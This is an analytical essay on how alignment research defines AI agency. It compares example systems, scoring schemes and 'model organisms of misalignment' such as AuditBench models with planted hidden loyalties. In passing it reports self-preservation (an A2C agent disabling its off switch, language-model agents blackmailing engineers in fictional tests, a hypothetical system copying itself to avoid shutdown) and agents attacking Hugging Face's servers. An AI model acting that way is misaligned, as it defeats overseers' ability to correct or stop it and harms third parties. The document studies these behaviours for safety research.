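| Case | Restricted goal | Explanatory value | Generalization | Far-sightedness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | yes | slight | slight | no | yes |
| Chess engine | yes | yes | on the board | within a game | yes |
| AlphaZero | yes | yes | on the board | within a game | yes |
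| Gridworld agents | usually | usually | varies | within an episode | varies |
| Language-model agents | partly | usually | yes | partly | partly |
| Humans | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Corporations | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Natural selection | disputed | for single traits | yes | no | no |

No case passes every test without qualification. Humans can look decades ahead but are often inefficient, while chess engines are very efficient but can't look beyond the game. Whether a person or an engine is the better example of goal-directedness therefore depends on which test matters more.

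Far-sightedness is a requirement mainly in alignment writing. A rat that presses a lever for sugar looks only seconds ahead, and psychologists still call its behaviour goal-directed. Alignment researchers add the requirement because staying in operation, gathering resources and deceiving a trainer usually help an agent only later. That is sensible when thinking about risk, but the machines researchers understand best either fail the requirement that matters most to arguments about shutdown or meet it only within a game.

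Some researchers would choose a definition of "agent" that makes the arguments about AI risk work, and would reject the arguments if no definition did. Others reply that nobody can rule out every possible definition, so it is better to start from what people already mean by the word. Both approaches seem useful, but only the first shows whether a system that meets the definition is dangerous.

The link between goal-directedness and efficiency is also open to question. Jessica Taylor, an alignment researcher, proposed a design called a quantilizer, which ranks possible plans and picks at random from the best few per cent. Suppose a system has 1,000 plans for making paperclips, and the highest-ranked one involves seizing every steel mill in the world. A maximiser would always choose that plan, whereas a quantilizer would choose it 10 per cent of the time if it picked from the best 10 plans,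 and 1 per cent of the time if it picked from the best 100. The quantilizer is deliberately less efficient, but it seems odd to say that it has less of a goal.

### Four scales instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, avoid a single measure of agency. They score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions, so that regulators can match safeguards to the kind of system:

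- Autonomy is how much a system does without outside direction. They adapted this scale from the one for self-driving cars. At level 2 a person must be ready to take over at any time, and at level 4 the system can do everything alone in certain circumstances.
- Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter to people.
- Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly, at level 1, to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order, at level 4. At level 5 the system also generates goals of its own.
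- Generality runs from one task, at level 1, through a family of related tasks, at level 2, to everything that people can do intellectually, at level 5.

The efficacy scores in their table follow a simple rule. A system gets 1, 2 or 3 points for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive influence, plus 1 point if its environment is simulated, 2 if it affects the world only through people, or 3 if it acts on physical things directly. Its efficacy score is the total minus 1, except that a system that can only observe scores 0.

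They scored four systems this way:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Much newer models have replaced both language models, so their scores are out of date, but the method still applies. It shows why it may be a mistake to ask which of two systems is more of an agent. On every dimension, Claude scores at least as high as ChatGPT and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car scores at least as high as AlphaGo. The other three of the six possible pairs can't be ranked without deciding how much each dimension counts. For example, Claude is more general than the car, but the car is more autonomous and has more effect on the world.

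The scores also depend on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo an efficacy of 1 because the rules constrain it and it can affect only the game. But they also say it has complete mastery of that domain, and comprehensive influence over a simulated environment would score 3. A thermostat would score 3 too, since it has a constrained influence on a physical room. The scale is a rough guide to how much harm a system could do, but it gives little information about whether the system has a mind or a plan.

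The scale also has a gap between its second and third kinds of environment. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted on real computers, with no person in between, but did not move physical objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could already send commands to other companies' software, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat as an addition to its mainly indirect influence. Newer agents often act mainly in this way, so the scale needs a category for it.

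None of the four dimensions describes what the goal is. Two systems could have the same profile even if one would accept a shutdown and the other would copy itself to another server to avoid it.

### Three claims across the cases

Three claims are common in alignment arguments: an agent will resist being switched off, it will pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, and its behaviour fits a utility function. The eight cases support these claims to very different degrees.

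A planner has a reason to resist shutdown if it represents whether it is running, can affect whether it keeps running, and has a goal that being off would hinder. Thermostats, chess engines and AlphaZero don't meet the first two conditions. A learning system may not need to meet the first, since an A2C agent learned to disable its off switch from reward alone. Language-model agents can meet all three, and some have blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Companies often fight closure, but owners also wind up profitable ones. Natural selection has no off switch, although it produced animals that struggle to stay alive.

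People meet all three conditions, but they usually pursue a goal within ordinary limits. Someone who needs a taxi to the station doesn't book five in case four fail to arrive, even though this would improve the odds of catching the train. Whether a goal leads to extreme measures therefore depends partly on how the agent thinks about it. "Catch the train" and "make the chance of catching the train as high as possible" are different goals, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce.

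The claim that a system ends up with a different goal applies only where reward, selection or pay has shaped the system. It is clearly true of the CoinRun agent. AlphaZero shows no sign of it, and there a high reward and a win are the same thing in every position. People's goals differ both from what evolution favoured and from the reward signals in their own brains, and a manager who earns a share of revenue will set a price that reduces the firm's profit. Across these cases, the mismatch appears when the training situations don't separate the intended goal from a substitute, a condition that developers can look for.

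If any utility function is allowed, anything can be described as maximising one. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) cites an even simpler proof of this than Shah's, from early work on inferring goals from behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. As with Shah's function, this means the reward can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

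A stricter version of the claim is that one simple function predicts what the system will do in new situations. This is nearly true of a chess engine when it is playing chess. It is false of people, as Allais's gambles show, and only roughly true of firms. Language models rank outcomes consistently, but these rankings did not motivate them in the one competition designed to test whether they would.

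The usual argument that capable agents will come to fit such a function also assumes that they can rank every pair of options. Suppose a woman prefers a teaching job with a £1,000 bonus to the same job without one, but has no preference between either of these and a nursing job. If she were willing to switch between jobs when she has no preference, someone could lead her from teaching with the bonus to nursing, and from there to teaching without it, leaving her £1,000 worse off. She can avoid this by moving only to jobs she strictly prefers to the one she has. She never has to decide how teaching compares with nursing, so she doesn't need a complete ranking.

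### Disputes that survive a change of example

Some disagreements mostly disappear once both sides specify the system. Omohundro and the Utrecht author can agree about a program that makes only legal chess moves, and perhaps also about a robot that can reach its own power supply. Tomasello ranked a thermostat as closer to agency than a language model is, but that ranking looks much weaker once the language model example includes the tools and the loop. Hinton and LeCun differ partly because a wish to survive can come from evolution or from reasoning about subgoals, and an argument against the first source doesn't rule out the second.

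Other disagreements persist even when both sides use the same case. Yudkowsky and Hanson both looked at AlphaGo Zero and drew opposite conclusions about the speed of progress. Pope and his critics accept most of the same facts about evolution. Byrnes has the same kind of learning agent in mind as Silver and Sutton, but disagrees with them about whether user feedback could correct its reward in time. In the first two disputes, the sides largely agree about what has happened and disagree about which future systems will resemble it. To settle these disputes, the sides would need to agree on how to draw conclusions about unstudied systems from studied ones, and a better description of AlphaGo Zero wouldn't help much.

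### What a shared example would have to provide

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "exemplar" for the solved problems from which students learn a science. A physics student who has worked out how a ball rolls down a slope learns to see a swinging pendulum as a problem of the same kind. Solving the first problem teaches the student to recognise similar cases, which a definition alone may not do.

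Biologists do something similar with model organisms such as fruit flies, mice and yeast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes an influential account by the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli. They ask about an organism's target, meaning the phenomena it represents, and its scope, meaning how many other species the results apply to. They also stress the shared techniques, conventions and institutions that keep an organism useful. For example, the Wistar Institute standardised laboratory rats in 1906, and because the rats varied little, other laboratories could reproduce results more easily.

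These accounts suggest that an example can serve as a shared exemplar for alignment only if newcomers learn from it, laboratories work on the same materials, and researchers agree on how far its results extend. Computer chess met the first two requirements, but McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies was essentially that the field had neglected the third.

CoinRun illustrates the third requirement. Its target is clear, since the agent competently pursues a substitute for the intended goal, but its scope is unclear because nobody knows how many trained systems would do the same. Biologists often rely on shared ancestry to extend their results to other species, though philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. A chess engine and a language model have no comparable relationship. Two language models trained on similar text by similar methods have something closer to one, which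 is a good reason to expect results to transfer more readily between them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes exemplars from surrogates. An exemplar represents a whole class, as the zebrafish does in research on how vertebrate embryos develop. A surrogate stands in for a particular target, such as a human patient, and has to respond to an intervention as the target would. Doctors can eventually test in people what they found in mice, but alignment researchers whose target is a future system can't check their results against it until someone builds it.

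### Models built to misbehave

In the 2023 post *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger and others proposed that researchers deliberately create AI systems with dangerous traits and study them. They gave the plan the same name. Such systems are mainly useful for testing safety measures and finding out how the traits arise.

Researchers testing a safety measure want a model organism that is a severe case, because a measure that catches a very well-hidden motive should catch most others. Researchers studying how a trait arises want a realistic case that ordinary training could have produced. The discussion of *Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction and adds that researchers might also train a model to have a dangerous ability to see how hard that is.

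*On Model Organisms* points out that the term "model organism" is misleading for an AI system that someone has trained to be disloyal. Biologists found their model organisms in the wild, and these share ancestors with the species they represent. The disloyal AI system is more like a mutant, such as a mouse without a particular gene. If the mouse is white, the gene probably helped to make brown pigment, but this isn't evidence that white mice are common. Generations of breeding have altered laboratory animals too, so the contrast isn't complete. It is still a good reason not to treat a deliberately disloyal model as evidence that ordinary training produces disloyalty.

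Changing one trait may also damage the rest of the system. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal 2026 report, tested three existing collections of altered models. Models in the first had unusual characters, such as a poetic one. Those in the second, AuditBench, had hidden behaviours such as secret loyalties, and those in the third had become broadly malicious after narrow harmful training. Most still did well on a standard test of knowledge, but almost all had much less consistent preferences than the models they came from, and they followed instructions less well.

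Some of the AuditBench models also repeated their training material unprompted. Their training documents described a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. Of 18,584 responses, 15.2 per cent mentioned the system or its fictional maker. The researchers examined 300 of these and judged 41 per cent completely irrelevant to the request, which suggests that about 6 per cent of all responses brought up the fiction for no reason. When asked what had inspired a book's author, one model replied that it was PRISM-4's way of communicating. An auditor could detect such a model without any method for detecting a hidden motive.

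Critics of the report thought that "fried" was too strong. One of AuditBench's developers explained that the team had trained its models without private reasoning, which probably explains the report's finding that a model often failed to reason properly before answering. Another reader noted that a model trained to be poetic will naturally be worse at following precise instructions. The measure of consistent preferences also comes from *Utility Engineering*, and consistent rankings may not affect what a model does. The repeated training material is the most serious finding because it directly undermines the use of these models to test auditors.

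Researchers are beginning to build on one another's model organisms. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites both the Arcadia report and "Training a misaligned reward seeker", a 2026 project by Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and Hubinger. The field therefore shares some materials, but it doesn't yet have agreed rules for generalizing results from them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that it is hard to judge whether a training method is realistic when AI companies don't publish theirs in full.

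### What the texts use

Shared training is easier to find in the field than a shared example. Russell and Norvig's textbook, whose first edition in 1995 had the phrase "intelligent agent" on its cover, defines an agent as anything that we can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. This definition easily covers seven of the eight cases, and arguably the eighth, natural selection, so it doesn't encourage students to start from any one of them.

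Later definitions are narrower in different ways. Of the seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, one requires a system to pursue its own agenda, while another requires it to meet its designers' objectives. One from 2023 describes simulated characters who wake up, cook breakfast and go to work. One from 2024 defines AI agents as systems powered by language models, which would exclude AlphaGo.

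A sample of eight texts that either define agents or predict what advanced ones will do gives a similar picture. Their main examples are:

- Omohundro, 2008: a chess-playing robot
- Hubinger and colleagues on learned optimization, 2019: natural selection and the human brain, along with an agent in a maze
- Turner and colleagues, 2019: small Markov decision processes and Pac-Man
- Kenton and colleagues, 2022: a mouse in a gridworld, a firm and a rock
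- Silver and Sutton, 2025: a program that proves theorems and an imagined fitness assistant
- Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025: a chess engine and natural selection
- Abel and colleagues, 2025: a thermostat and a rock
- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025: AlphaGo, two language models and a self-driving car

No type of example is prominent in more than three of these texts, even if all programs that play board games count as one type. The sample is small and deliberately varied, and what counts as a main example is partly a matter of judgement. The sample is enough to show that the field has no universal example, but not to measure how popular each type is. Language-model agents may be becoming the default in experiments, because they are easy to obtain and companies already sell them. But people who use the same systems can still disagree about how to interpret the results.

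### Whether agency is one kind of thing

The field might lack a shared example because "agent" doesn't name a single kind of thing. Chemists can learn the melting point of all gold by testing one piece, but testing one vehicle reveals very little about vehicles in general, since the word covers both bicycles and ships. If "agent" is more like "vehicle" than "gold", researchers should expect their findings to apply to narrower groups, such as planners or systems with long-term goals, and not to all agents.

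Some of the cases show planning, adaptation or far-reaching goals without the others, which is good evidence for this view. It also counts against treating every real agent as an imperfect version of an ideal utility maximiser that must get closer to the ideal as it becomes more capable. But the features may occur together more often in future, because developers have commercial reasons to combine them. A system that could run a company would be more valuable if it planned, adapted and kept its goals for years.

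In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) argue that the concept of an agent carries too many assumptions about people. Broader definitions have included too much, and some might count even soap bubbles as agents. They reserve full autonomy for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only living organisms. They say that language-model agents only give an impression of agency, and that talk of their beliefs or plans adds nothing to a mathematical description of the network.

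Self-maintenance may be important for understanding life, but it doesn't reliably indicate danger, since a program that can't repair itself can still attack another company's servers. The point about mathematics is also too broad, because Dennett's Martians could make the same point about people's beliefs and plans.

Abel and colleagues defend a subtler view, that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer's frame of reference. They start from four common requirements and argue that each depends on a choice:

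- An agent has a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, an observer can include a learning program's random number generator in the agent or leave it out.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies it as the source depends on which variables the modeller included, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
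- An agent has a goal. A broken thermostat that always chooses 20°C could have the goal of choosing 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We need some further principle to exclude these.
- An agent adapts. Observers have to decide which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The last choice explains why it is hard to say whether a frozen network adapts. The network's actions change with what it observes, but its policy stays the same. Someone who counts a change in actions as adapting will disagree with someone who requires a change in policy, even if both are right about the network.

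However, Abel and colleagues go too far when they call these choices arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who both measure a car's speed relative to the road can agree on the answer. Some frames suit a question better than others. If we want to know whether a finished system will cope when someone rewires its controls, we should leave its training process outside the boundary, but we should include it if we want to predict what the company's next model will be like. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive power might help to choose between frames, and they leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof of their claim to later work.

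If different questions call for different frames, several examples should work better than one. Biologists, for instance, never relied on a single species. The organisms in a 1990 report on the Human Genome Project included a bacterium, a yeast, a fruit fly, a roundworm and a mouse. Critics say that even this approach neglects most species by concentrating on a few favoured organisms.

Comparing examples is most informative when they differ in only one respect. In the off-switch grid, A2C and Rainbow differed only in how they learned, so that difference must explain why only A2C pressed the button. Comparing two CoinRun agents that differ only in where the coin appeared during training shows how much varied training helps. A thermostat and a person differ in so many ways that comparing them explains much less.

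Having many examples lets an author choose whichever one favours the conclusion. Ankeny and Leonelli's questions about target and scope partly remedy this problem. If someone cites A2C's behaviour as evidence that advanced AI will resist shutdown, a critic can ask which other systems the result is supposed to cover and point out that it doesn't cover Rainbow.
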